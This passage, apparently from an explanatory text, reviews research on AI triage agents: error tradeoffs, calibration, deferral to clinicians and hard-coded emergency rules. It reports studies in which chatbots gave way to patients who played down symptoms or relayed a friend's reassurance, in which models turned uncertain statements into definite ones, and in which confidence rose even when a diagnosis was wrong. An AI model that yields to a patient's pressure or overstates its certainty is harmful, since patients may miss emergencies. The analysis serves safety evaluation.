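If a missed emergency counts as much as 50 false alarms, the agent is still well worth having. Its one missed emergency and 98 false alarms are equivalent to 148 false alarms, compared with 1,000 for escalating nobody and 980 for escalating everybody. Suppose the developer makes the agent less ready to escalate, so that sensitivity falls to 90% and specificity rises to 95%. It then misses two emergencies and raises 49 false alarms, which is equivalent to 149 false alarms. The two versions are almost equally good by this measure, although the second gives clinicians half as many false alarms to deal with.

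Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well an agent identifies emergencies. The first version classifies about 90% of patients correctly and the second about 95%, but an agent that never escalated anyone would reach about 98%, because only about 2% of patients are emergencies. Useful test results therefore have to include separate figures for missed emergencies and false alarms, along with how common emergencies were.

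### Sentinel, an agent that sorts home readings

Triage can start with readings a patient sends from home rather than with a conversation. Many patients with long-term illnesses send them every day, and most of the readings need no action. AnsibleHealth, a US company that monitors such patients, built an agent called Sentinel to find the ones that do. *From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent.

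Sentinel takes a reading from a blood-pressure cuff, an oxygen sensor or a scale. It runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and has 21 tools, most of which fetch parts of the patient's record, such as diagnoses, medicines, earlier readings, hospital stays and notes of phone calls. The model chooses which tools to use. It made about ten tool calls per reading on average, and about fourteen for readings it rated as emergencies.

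It then puts the reading into one of four classes:

- **Emergency:** someone contacts the patient within 60 minutes.
- **Urgent:** someone contacts the patient within 24 hours.
- **Monitor:** a clinician reviews the reading within 14 days.
- **Not an issue:** nobody needs to act.

Sentinel's instructions set a low threshold for escalation. If it is unsure whether a reading is an emergency or merely urgent, it must choose emergency whenever immediate danger is possible. However, it must not escalate a case solely because the patient has many illnesses or has had no recent contact with a clinician.

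Kim and colleagues tested Sentinel on 500 past readings from 340 patients. Three doctors and three nurse practitioners sorted the same readings by urgency, with three of the six reviewing each one. At least two of the three agreed on 467 readings, and the majority verdict served as the correct answer. Sentinel caught 23 of the 24 emergencies. The researchers also compared it with two simpler systems, one that used fixed limits and one that looked for departures from the patient's readings over the previous 30 days.

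| System | Emergency or urgent readings flagged (of 104) | Other readings flagged by mistake (of 363) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | 92 | 52 |
| Fixed limits | 102 | 148 |
| Patient's own last 30 days | 19 | 22 |

The fixed limits missed the least but produced almost three times as many false alarms as Sentinel. The personal limits did badly because a reading that had been abnormal for weeks counted as normal for that patient.

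Sentinel rated 56 readings as emergencies, and the clinicians agreed on 23 of them, or 41%. Emergencies made up 5.1% of this sample. If they made up 2%, as in the example above, and the error rates stayed the same, only about one in five of Sentinel's emergency ratings would be right.

The clinicians often disagreed among themselves, so Sentinel may have been right on some of the readings counted as errors. All three reviewers agreed on only 43% of readings. Two clinicians gave the same rating 60% of the time on average, and Sentinel matched an individual clinician 62% of the time. In one case, most reviewers saw no issue with a weight of 72 kg for an 87-year-old who had left hospital the day before. Sentinel rated the reading urgent because it found that the patient had gained more than 5 kg in about two days, which suggested a build-up of fluid. Two physicians who looked at the case again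 rated it at least as urgent.

Those two physicians re-examined the 17 readings that Sentinel had rated at least two classes above the majority. They eventually agreed that all 17 deserved a higher rating than the majority had given, but that six deserved a lower one than Sentinel's. They could see Sentinel's reasoning while they decided, which may have swayed them. Kim and colleagues also chose only these 17 of the 105 over-triaged readings for this review, and none of the 38 that Sentinel had rated too low.

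A further comparison measured each clinician, and Sentinel, against the other two reviewers of the same reading. Sentinel caught 39 of 40 emergencies and the clinicians caught 24 of 40. A reading can count up to three times in these totals, so the 40 emergencies come from fewer than 40 readings. The clinicians worked from a prepared summary and typically spent 7 to 28 seconds on each reading. The result supports the idea that an agent can be more thorough than a clinician working quickly, but it is weaker evidence about how an agent compares with a clinician who has time to investigate.

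AnsibleHealth, which had a stake in the outcome, paid for the study and supplied the patients' data. Its founder and chief executive designed the system and helped write the paper, and all six clinician reviewers are co-authors affiliated with the company. The system and the data are proprietary, which makes an independent check difficult. The study did not follow what happened to patients, so it is unknown whether Sentinel's ratings prevent hospital stays or deaths.

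### ChatGPT Health and the dispute over its missed emergencies

*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) reports that researchers were auditing online symptom checkers with written cases by 2015, and that later audits found their triage was still weak. Researchers usually entered a complete case and checked the final urgency level.

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues applied a similar method to ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched to the public in January 2026 (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026). They wrote 30 scenarios, each with one version that gave only symptoms and another that added measurements such as blood test results. They also varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether the patient passed on a misleading remark from someone else, for a total of 960 prompts. ChatGPT Health could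 not ask questions and had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately.

It chose too low an urgency level in 33 of 64 answers (52%) about clear emergencies. It also chose too high a level in 65% of clear non-urgent cases, though it sent none of those patients to an emergency department. In a separate set of 128 answers about textbook emergencies, such as stroke and severe allergic reaction, it missed none.

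Of the 33 missed emergencies, 28 were worsening asthma attacks and the other five were diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. ChatGPT Health often recognised the condition but still told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In one asthma case it noted an early sign of failing ventilation, then treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. The 58-year-old's heart attack would also be an untypical case, so a perfect score on textbook emergencies gives only limited assurance that it would be caught.

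In borderline cases, ChatGPT Health was more likely to change its recommendation when the patient reported someone else's opinion, such as a friend's view that it was nothing serious. It did so in 13% of answers with such a remark, compared with 3% without. Some of the remarks were falsely alarming, and only slightly more than half of all the changes were towards less urgent care.

Its suicide safeguard was also erratic. In one case, a patient reported thoughts of taking a lot of pills. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 versions without test results but in none of the 16 that added normal blood tests, although blood tests don't measure suicide risk.

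Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, argue that the 52% figure depends heavily on how the test worked. They gave the same 60 basic cases to six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and changed the case wording and answer format. The table gives the share of answers that were too low on the four cases behind the 52% figure.

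| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 21% |

None of the free-text answers told the patient to stay at home. They typically advised being seen the same day, and going to the emergency department if, for example, the patient's blood glucose was high. Two other language models, which had to assign each answer to one of the four levels, scored these as "within 24 to 48 hours". Across all 60 cases, about 60% of the free-text answers made escalation depend on information the model did not yet have. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also question the asthma case, because the physician who checked a sample of the answers did not think that the patient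 clearly needed an emergency department.

Their criticism weakens the 52% figure considerably, but it does not show that ChatGPT Health judges urgency correctly, because they did not test it. They also generated a new answer for each format, so the models may really have given less urgent advice in free text. In an earlier experiment on a different asthma case, they found the opposite effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency department when it had to answer with a letter, but always did in free text. A service therefore has to test its agent in the answer format that patients will see.

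Conditional advice is reasonable as one step in a conversation. A doctor on the phone might also ask a patient with diabetes to check their glucose, but would wait for the result before deciding how urgent the case is. An agent that gives the condition and ends the chat leaves the triage to the patient. It should instead keep the case open, ask for the reading, and escalate if none arrives within a few minutes.

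### Whether newer models ask before they advise

Hua and colleagues tested this step with 500 cases built from existing medical conversations and patient questions, each revealed in up to three stages. At every stage, the model had to choose the right action given the information so far: ask for more information, advise self-care, recommend non-urgent care, or recommend urgent care. They tested eleven models on 269 stages twice, once with instructions to be brief, safe and focused on action.

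Even with that instruction, the models asked for more information in only 33.5% of the stages where they should have. Most often they recommended a non-urgent appointment instead. When they had the whole case, they chose the right action 74% of the time on average, but they got every stage right in only 35% of cases. Hua and colleagues point out that early advice can end the conversation, so the patient may never mention the symptom that would have changed that advice.

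The balance between missed urgent cases and false alarms also varied widely between models. The last two columns below show what each model's error rates would mean for 1,000 patients, 20 of whom need urgent care.

| Model, with the instruction | Urgent cases missed | Other cases wrongly called urgent | Missed per 1,000 patients | False alarms per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.8% | 16.5% | 2 | 162 |
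| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.7% | 8.3% | 3 | 81 |
| Gemini Pro | 37.3% | 6.0% | 7 | 59 |

If one missed case counts as much as fifty false alarms, Claude Opus 4.7 does best of the three models and Gemini Pro clearly does worst. Claude's lead over the third model is uncertain, because they differ by only two missed cases out of 51. "Urgent" here covers cases that need same-day care as well as emergencies. GPT-5.5 helped write the cases and sorted the models' answers into the four actions, although two human reviewers agreed with 95% and 85% of its sorting in a sample.

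Models do better when a single message contains all the relevant facts. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested the chatbots on 112 psychiatric cases, each described in one such message, typically of more than 500 words. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), always by one level. Of all their errors, 97% were over-triage. In the missed emergencies, they often recognised that the patient was getting much worse but took the absence of suicidal intent or violence as a reason to wait a day or two. Few people in a crisis would write such a complete message, so an agent that has to draw out the facts may well miss more emergencies.

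Results also vary by model within one specialty. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three chatbots on questions about breathing problems. In high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 chose too low an urgency level in 8% of answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. These figures are rough because each is based on only 50 answers, but even ChatGPT-5.5 would miss more emergencies than the agent in the 1,000-patient example.

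### People with a chatbot did worse than the chatbot alone

In the main part of their study, Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested what happens when members of the public use a chatbot. They recruited 1,298 people in the UK and asked each to imagine experiencing up to two of the ten scenarios at home. They randomly assigned people to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Everyone then chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered.

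People using a chatbot chose the right level of urgency less than 44.2% of the time, which was no better than the control group. The chatbots alone did so 56.3% of the time. People using a chatbot also named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly worse than the control group, compared with 94.9% for the chatbots alone.

Information got lost in both directions between people and the chatbots. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out something important. The chatbots still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of all conversations, but they named about two conditions on average, most of them wrong, and people were not good at picking the right one. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. When two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages, the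 chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The participants were not ill, and people in real pain may describe their symptoms better or worse. The three models are also long out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about a current agent. The communication problem may persist with newer models, though, because it arises partly from what people leave out and how they interpret the reply. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with simulated patients, who did better than the real people and whose results were a poor predictor of theirs. This is a reason to be careful with the many newer tests that use simulated patients or complete written cases.

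Other software has had better results with the public. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues of a symptom-assessment platform. After using it, patients were less uncertain and made more appropriate use of health services. A clinical agent should probably resemble such a platform more than the chatbots in the Oxford study. It should lead the interview and end with one instruction about where to go and how soon, without a list of possible diseases for the patient to choose from.

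### Rules that the model cannot override

Better instructions may be part of the remedy. Fraile Navarro and colleagues told several models to consider separately how serious a condition might be and how soon a doctor must see the patient. GPT-5.3 Instant then chose an acceptable level in 90% of the cases, the highest score in their study, though they ran this test only once. But the model still makes the decision, and a patient can talk a model out of a correct decision.

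British researchers tested five free chatbots with seven fictional patients who had signs of sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. Mediafax's *AI îi face pe plac pacientului* reports the results, which the team presented at a European congress on lung disease in 2026. When the patients cooperated, the chatbots kept to the correct advice to see a specialist in all 350 conversations. When the same patients, with the same medical facts, played down their symptoms and refused tests, the chatbots kept to that advice in only 225 of 350 conversations (64%). Among these uncooperative patients, the rate was 32% for one who had already fallen asleep while driving.

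The software around the model should therefore check a short list of emergency rules after every message. If a rule applies, the software sets the case to emergency and shows the patient an instruction that clinicians wrote in advance. The model can raise the urgency of a case on its own, but once a rule has applied, only a clinician can lower it, so a friend's opinion or the patient's reluctance has no effect.

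The list must be short because broad rules cause too many false alarms, as the fixed limits did in the Sentinel study. It should cover combinations that clinicians would never want to leave to judgement, and the model can assess everything else. The rules also depend on how the model records what the patient writes. If the 58-year-old writes "clammy" and the model does not record this as sweating, a rule about sweating will not apply. The developer should test each rule with many wordings of the same facts, and with irrelevant additions such as the normal blood test results that were present when the crisis banner failed to appear.

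Mandatory red-flag questions make the urgency decision depend less on how patients word their symptoms. For each type of complaint, the software keeps a list of dangerous symptoms and does not let the agent recommend staying at home until the patient has answered a question about each one. Simple questions with "yes", "no" and "not sure" buttons are safest, because the software can read the answers without using the model. The software treats a skipped question as unknown, never as "no".

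The agent also has to reassess the case whenever something changes, using the whole record and not just the latest message. In both the asthma and the ketoacidosis cases that ChatGPT Health missed, the danger was in how the illness was likely to progress. A wheeze that hasn't eased after four puffs of an inhaler is more worrying than the same wheeze before any treatment. So the agent should store the time of each symptom and reading, and ask whether things are better or worse than an hour ago. It should also treat silence after a worrying message as a change.

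For the 58-year-old, the rules might work like this:

| What happens | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Patient with diabetes reports indigestion, nausea and sweating | Sets the case to emergency and starts the call for help before any question |
| Patient writes that it was probably the curry | Records the remark and keeps the level |
| Patient does not answer the question about breathlessness | Records "unknown" and asks once more |
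| Patient reports an ache in the jaw | Records the time and alerts the clinician and the ambulance service |
| Patient says the sweating has stopped and asks to cancel the ambulance | Keeps the level and connects the patient to the clinician, who decides |

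## Recognising when a case is beyond the agent

A clinical agent can reach its limits in four ways. It may lack a fact that would settle the question, such as which medicines the patient takes. It may have every fact it could get over chat and still be unable to choose between two explanations. The patient may be unlike anyone in the agent's tests, so nobody knows how often the agent is right about such people. Or the patient may want something the service has not authorised, which the agent has to decline even if it could answer correctly.

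Each of the four limits needs its own detector and response, because a single confidence score cannot cover them all. For example, an agent may be confident and correct about a dose it has no authority to change.

| Limit | Example | Detector | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The record doesn't show whether the patient takes blood thinners | Checklist of facts for each complaint | Ask |
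| Uncertain answer | Reflux and an ulcer fit the history equally well | Confidence score and a threshold | Defer to a clinician |
| Unfamiliar case | The patient has a transplanted heart, and no test case did | Comparison of the patient with the test cases | Stop advising and hand over |
| Task outside scope | A patient with a cough asks about stopping an antidepressant | Fixed list of permitted tasks | Refuse and refer |

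If the agent mistakes a missing fact for an uncertain answer, it calls a clinician about something it could have resolved by asking a question. It can also mistake an unfamiliar case for a missing fact, and then it keeps asking questions whose answers it can't interpret.

A conversation can also move outside the agent's scope partway through. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy et al., 2026), the full account of the Boston study of AMIE, reports that this happened with two of the 114 patients who started a chat. One case concerned pregnancy and the other mental health, both of which the study excluded. Staff had screened everyone beforehand, but these two patients wanted to discuss something other than the reason for the visit in their charts. The software therefore has to check every message against the list of permitted tasks.

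### Calibration and selective answering

An agent is well calibrated if, among all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are right. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 diagnoses and states its confidence in each (the numbers are invented):

| Stated confidence | Diagnoses | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 450 | 90% | 5 points |
| 85% | 300 | 225 | 75% | 10 points |
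| 65% | 200 | 110 | 55% | 10 points |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, the average of the gaps, each weighted by its share of the answers. Here it is 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 7.5 points, or 0.075. The measure ignores the direction of the gaps, so an underconfident agent can score as badly as an overconfident one.

This agent is overconfident at every confidence level, but the diagnoses it is more confident in are more often right. It can therefore answer the cases where its confidence is high and leave the rest to a clinician. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and safety depends on the error rate among those cases.

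| Agent answers when its confidence is | Coverage | Error rate among answered cases | Correct diagnoses withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | 100% | 21.5% | 0 |
| 85% or more | 80% | 15.6% | 110 |
| 95% | 50% | 10% | 335 |

The strictest setting halves the error rate to 10%, but it also sends clinicians 500 cases, 335 of which the agent had right. A developer who reports only the error rate leaves out these handovers.

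Selective answering requires more than good calibration. An agent that gave every diagnosis a confidence of 78.5% would be perfectly calibrated on these 1,000 cases, but its confidence would not help anyone decide which diagnoses to withhold. Researchers therefore also measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, usually with the AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

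### Chow's rule for when to abstain

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the best threshold in papers on character recognition in 1957 and 1970. Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer 0, and an abstention *c*. If the agent's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected cost of answering is 1 − *p*. The agent should abstain when that is at least as large as *c*, which means:

*p* ≤ 1 − *c*

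*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a yes-or-no question with *c* = 0.2. The program answers "yes" if the probability of yes is above 80%, "no" if it is below 20%, and abstains in between. The decision is the same at 88% as at 96%, so the estimate has to be accurate mainly near the thresholds.

The penalty for abstaining can differ from patient to patient, so *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) defines it as a function of the case. It also depends on the place. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of triage in Nigerian primary care, scores the same decisions under different penalty tables. One sets the penalty for a missed emergency at 50 and gives referrals a low penalty. Another, for regions whose hospitals are nearly full, sets a penalty of 8 for an unnecessary emergency referral.

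In its simple form, Chow's rule treats all mistakes as equally bad, which is dangerous in medicine. With *c* = 0.2, an agent that is 90% sure of acid reflux would answer "reflux", even if there is a 10% chance of a heart attack. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a more general rule, in which the agent abstains when the expected loss reaches *c*. The loss can then count a missed heart attack far more heavily than other mistakes. The escalation threshold does the same, and the agent has to apply it before considering deferral.

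The rule also needs correct probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are far from correct. With *c* = 0.2, the invented agent would answer at a stated confidence of 85%, but only 75% of those answers are right, so it should have abstained. The developer can correct this by replacing each stated confidence with the measured accuracy, but the correction holds only as long as new patients resemble those used to measure it.

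### Deferring to a clinician who is also fallible

Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to abstaining. In remote care, though, a deferred case goes to a clinician, who may also be wrong and may not be available. Learning to defer accounts for this by having the agent hand over a case when its own expected error is greater than the clinician's expected error plus a penalty for delay.

Suppose a patient has had a mild stomach ache for a week and has no red flags. The agent has an 8% chance of making the wrong decision, a clinician has a 5% chance, and a twenty-minute wait does as much expected harm as another 2% chance of error. Deferring therefore does as much expected harm as a 7% chance of error, which is less than the agent's 8%, so the agent defers.

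If no clinician is free for six hours, the wait might add 6 percentage points of risk to the clinician's 5% error rate. Deferring would then carry a total risk of 11%, compared with 8% if the agent decides itself. The agent's own decision is better whenever the delay adds more than 3 points. Even then, the agent should not act as if it were sure. It can give cautious advice that fits both likely explanations, book the first available clinician, and ask the patient for updates in the meantime. It should also check whether the patient could be seen elsewhere. If an urgent-care centre could see the patient within the hour, with the same 5% error rate and 1 point of added risk from the trip, the total risk would be 6%, lower than for either other option.

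This comparison applies only to decisions the agent has permission to make. An agent without authority to prescribe still may not do so when no clinician is available. Deferrals also lengthen the queue, so a rule that suits one patient can increase the harm from delay for the next.

A second model learns from past cases which kinds the clinician handles better than the agent, using the agent's answer, the clinician's answer and the confirmed diagnosis for each case. The clinician's average error is not enough to determine this, because cases that are hard for the agent may also be hard for clinicians.

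Google DeepMind's CoDoC, published in 2023, applied the idea to medical images. It compared the image model's scores and clinicians' readings with confirmed results to learn in which range of scores the clinician was more reliable. On past mammograms from the United Kingdom, it cut false positives by a quarter without missing more cancers. In 2024 MediQ addressed a related decision in conversations. *DoC* (Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh, 2026) reports that MediQ used a separate module to decide whether to answer or ask the patient another question.

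Some recent systems defer to other software. *ConfTriage* (2026) describes a language model that estimates whether a lung nodule is cancerous and passes some cases to a specialist image model. *L2D-Clinical* (2026) describes a small text classifier that deferred to a large language model on 7% of cases in one dataset and 16.8% in another, for instance when the text contained hedging words. Software is always available and answers in seconds, so these results are weak evidence of how well deferral would work with a doctor who is busy with someone else.

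### Conformal prediction and the limits of its guarantee

In conformal prediction, the agent produces a set of possible answers, and the method guarantees how often the set contains the right one. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Knowing When to Abstain* to measure the uncertainty of language models on medical exam questions.

To get a 90% guarantee from 99 past cases with confirmed diagnoses, the developer takes the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis in each case and subtracts it from 1 to get a score. The developer then sorts the scores and takes the 90th lowest as the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.85, the agent keeps every diagnosis for a new patient that scores 0.85 or less, meaning a probability of at least 15%. If only one diagnosis remains, the agent can answer. If several remain, it should ask another question or defer. Machcha and colleagues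 found that larger sets generally went with lower accuracy, although GPT-4.1 was sometimes an exception, so the size of the set is a useful warning.

Suppose the model gives the 58-year-old with indigestion a 55% probability of reflux, 20% of gastritis, 10% of gallstones, 10% of a heart attack and 5% of low blood sugar. The set contains reflux and gastritis but not heart attack. The guarantee still holds, because it requires only that the set include the correct diagnosis for 90% of patients on average. If heart attacks are rare among the service's patients, the method could miss every one of them and still meet the guarantee.

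A developer can set a separate threshold for each dangerous condition. But a 99% guarantee for heart attacks requires at least 99 confirmed heart attacks in the calibration data. With fewer, the method must include heart attack in every patient's set. It may be more practical to build sets of urgency levels and act on the most urgent level in each set.

The guarantee also assumes that new patients come from the same population as the past cases. It does not hold if the developer calibrates on exam questions or actors playing patients and then opens the service to the public, and it may not hold when a new clinic joins. It covers only one set of diagnoses per patient, so an agent that computes a new set after every message has more chances to drop the right diagnosis. The method can also choose only among the diagnoses the model lists.

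### Getting a confidence figure from a language model

The simplest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model for one. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) calls this the most practical method, because it needs no access to the model's internals, but notes that the figures are poorly calibrated without further training.

Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, asked six models 2,000 medical exam questions each, 100 from each of 20 specialties. After each answer, they asked the model to rate its certainty from 0 to 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest calibration error, at 0.060, followed by GPT-5 at 0.063. Gemini 2.5 was more accurate than Claude (90.4% against 88.6%) but worse calibrated, at 0.094, because it was overconfident. Specialty affected calibration even more than the choice of model did. The average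 error was 0.041 for skin disease and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. An agent's confidence can therefore be misleading in some specialties even when its overall calibration error is low.

A second method is to ask the same question many times and see whether the answers agree. *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy* (2025) describes the steps for questions about scans. The researchers generated 15 answers with a setting that encourages variety, grouped the answers that meant the same thing, and calculated the entropy of the groups, a measure of how spread out they are. If ten answers about the 58-year-old split into seven for reflux, two for gastritis and one for a heart attack, the entropy is about 1.16 bits. If all ten agree, it is zero. (For this patient, one answer in ten naming a heart attack is itself a reason to act,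 whatever the entropy.)

*Mind the Gap* (2025) compared several methods on clinical questions and found that this kind of entropy performed best overall, even with small models. It takes more time and computing power because the model has to answer repeatedly. Its main weakness is that a model can be consistently wrong. *Semantic Energy* (2025) gives an example in which five sampled answers agree on the same error, so the entropy is zero and the answer looks reliable.

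The same caution applies to *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026), which tested an agent that asks patients clarifying questions. With GPT-5.5, the agent named the same diagnosis all 500 times for a patient with ischaemic heart disease. But the researchers had fixed the agent's questions and its final hypothesis in advance and repeated only the last step of writing the answer. They point out that low variation does not by itself show that a diagnosis is correct. To test the whole agent, a developer would have to repeat the interview as well.

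A third method uses a second model to verify the first model's answer. *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that combining repeated questioning with an expert model as judge brought confidence closer to accuracy on questions about medical images. A verifier helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first model, which appears to be a real risk. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026), Srirag, Zhao and colleagues had six language models rate the urgency of emergency patients, and the models' ratings matched one another more closely than they matched the correct ratings. A second model's approval is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and a verifier is probably more useful if it checks the answer against the patient's record or a written guideline.

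Whichever method produces the figure, the software should store it as a number, because models tend to drop expressions of doubt when they rewrite text. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) tested three models on 1,200 clinical documents. When the models summarised or revised the text, they turned roughly two in five of the uncertain statements they kept into definite ones.

### Whether models notice what is missing

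In *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*, Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025) argued that models with expert-level exam scores still lack metacognition, the ability to judge the limits of their own knowledge. Their test, MetaMedQA, includes questions whose correct answer is missing from the options and questions that nobody could answer from the information given.

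Newer models do better on it. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) reports a rerun with GPT-5.5 and the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano.

| Measure | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Average stated confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| Calibration error | 0.276 | 0.062 |
| AUROC | 0.582 | 0.819 |
| Recognised that the right answer was missing | 19.1% | 67.8% |
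| Recognised that the question was unanswerable | 25.9% | 56.2% |

GPT-5.5's confidence is informative, so "lack essential metacognition" is too strong a description. But it failed to recognise almost 44% of the unanswerable questions, which a service would miss if it looked only at the calibration error.

Machcha and colleagues removed key facts from exam questions and added an option to abstain. Human annotators thought abstaining was right in about 78% of the altered questions they reviewed. They agreed with 71% of the model's abstentions, but it abstained in only 13% of the cases where they thought it should. Offering the option to abstain raised the models' uncertainty far more than removing the facts did. The models in this study are older than GPT-5.5, but the agent probably still needs "I can't tell" as an explicit choice at every decision.

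Conflicting facts may be harder to recognise than missing ones. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) gave GPT-4.1 nano 45 invented cases of memory loss, each in three wordings, and asked whether Alzheimer's disease or depression was the likelier cause. The model's confidence fell, as it should, when the case left out a fact such as a relative's account. But when the evidence moderately favoured Alzheimer's and some of it pointed to depression, the model was right only 44% of the time, while its confidence was still 73%. That result rests on nine answers from a small model, so it shows a kind of failure to test for, but not how common it is.

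In a conversation, the agent must also decide when it knows enough. Srirag and colleagues showed models and three emergency clinicians conversations between a triage nurse and a patient in five steps, letting them either rate the urgency or wait for more. Most models gave their rating a quarter or half of the way through the conversation after the opening complaint, whereas the clinicians tended to wait longer. On 50 simulated conversations, the clinicians' agreement with the correct ratings was between 0.89 and 0.94, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best model scored 0.295, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.280.

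Waiting for more conversation would not have closed the gap. When Srirag and colleagues had the models give a rating at every step, the ratings hardly improved as the conversation went on. Deleting the opening complaint changed the results, but deleting later parts made almost no difference. The models did not use the red flags in those later parts, even though they could identify them when asked. The clinicians' scores are unusually high for triage, so urgency may be more obvious in the simulated conversations than in real ones, but the models read the same text as the clinicians.

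Clinicians may also be more willing to defer than models, although the evidence is limited. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), a clinician reviewed a model's answers to a sample of 16 of the 60 triage cases and marked 6 as deferred. The model had deferred in 4 of the 60. In one of the six, the model had chosen the officially correct urgency level, but the clinician thought it had committed too soon. In another, the clinician interpreted the model's hedging as a deferral and thought it inappropriate because the case needed a definite urgent recommendation.

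Training can improve the timing. Ge and colleagues trained a small model, DoC, to follow an emergency crew's conversation and decide after every two utterances whether to name a diagnosis or wait. One part of its reward gave 1 point for a correct first diagnosis, −4.5 for a wrong one and −1.5 for never committing. On that part alone, committing has a higher expected reward than never committing when *p* − 4.5 × (1 − *p*) is greater than −1.5, or *p* is above about 55%. This is Chow's rule with a *c* of about 0.45, and a further penalty for delay pushes the model to commit even earlier. These reward values suit an assistant whose suggestions a crew can ignore. An agent that advises patients directly would need a much heavier penalty for being wrong.

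On 60 transcribed emergency simulations, DoC's first diagnosis was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 82.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 75.0% for GPT-6 Sol, both with their reasoning mode switched off. On 69 conversations from medical history-taking exams, all three were right only about half the time. A clinician who read the emergency transcripts step by step committed to a diagnosis slightly earlier than DoC. The clinician's first diagnosis was right less often (68.3% against 75.0% in the run compared), but the diagnosis after reading the full transcript was right more often (90% against 80%). So committing late doesn't always show better judgement, and in an ambulance there may be good reason to commit early. The same clinician, who knew the correct diagnoses when rating, judged DoC's behaviour helpful in 35 cases and harmful in 20. DoC only listens, so the study doesn't show whether it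 would ask the right question.

### Confidence rose whether or not AMIE was right

Exam questions and simulations don't show what happens to an agent's confidence with real patients. Brodeur and colleagues could examine this because AMIE kept a private differential diagnosis during each chat, with a probability for every condition, and updated it between messages. They compared these records with the final diagnoses, which doctors established from the patients' charts eight weeks after the visit.

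Researchers divided 98 conversations into 55 in which the top diagnosis in AMIE's final differential was correct and 43 in which it was not. In the successful conversations, the differential was already fairly accurate after the first exchange and improved as the patient said more. In the others, it was about as accurate at the end as at the start. But in both groups, AMIE's confidence in its top diagnosis rose and the entropy of its differential fell. The researchers found no significant difference in uncertainty between the groups.

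Some of the difference in accuracy arises because the groups were defined by whether the final answer was right. This does not affect the finding about confidence. If confidence had been a good guide, it should have stayed lower in the 43 conversations that ended with the wrong first choice. A confidence threshold would have made AMIE defer early in many conversations, then let it answer at the end whether its first choice was right or wrong.

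AMIE's design may explain part of the rise in confidence. It moves through fixed phases, and in one it tries to narrow the differential and become more confident before it gives the patient an assessment. A developer could test this by adding irrelevant exchanges to a recorded chat. If confidence still goes up, it partly reflects the length of the conversation.

The analysis has weaknesses. Another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded the differential at each turn and was given the final diagnosis beforehand. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test had confirmed that diagnosis. AMIE also ran on Gemini 2.5 models from 2025, without the patient's record or a physical examination, and some patients would have been impossible to diagnose from a chat. Their inclusion makes the result more worrying, because confidence should have stayed low for these patients. Newer models may do better, as GPT-5.5 does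 on exam questions, but their developers would have to show this at each turn of conversations with real patients.

### If a model can't report its own ignorance

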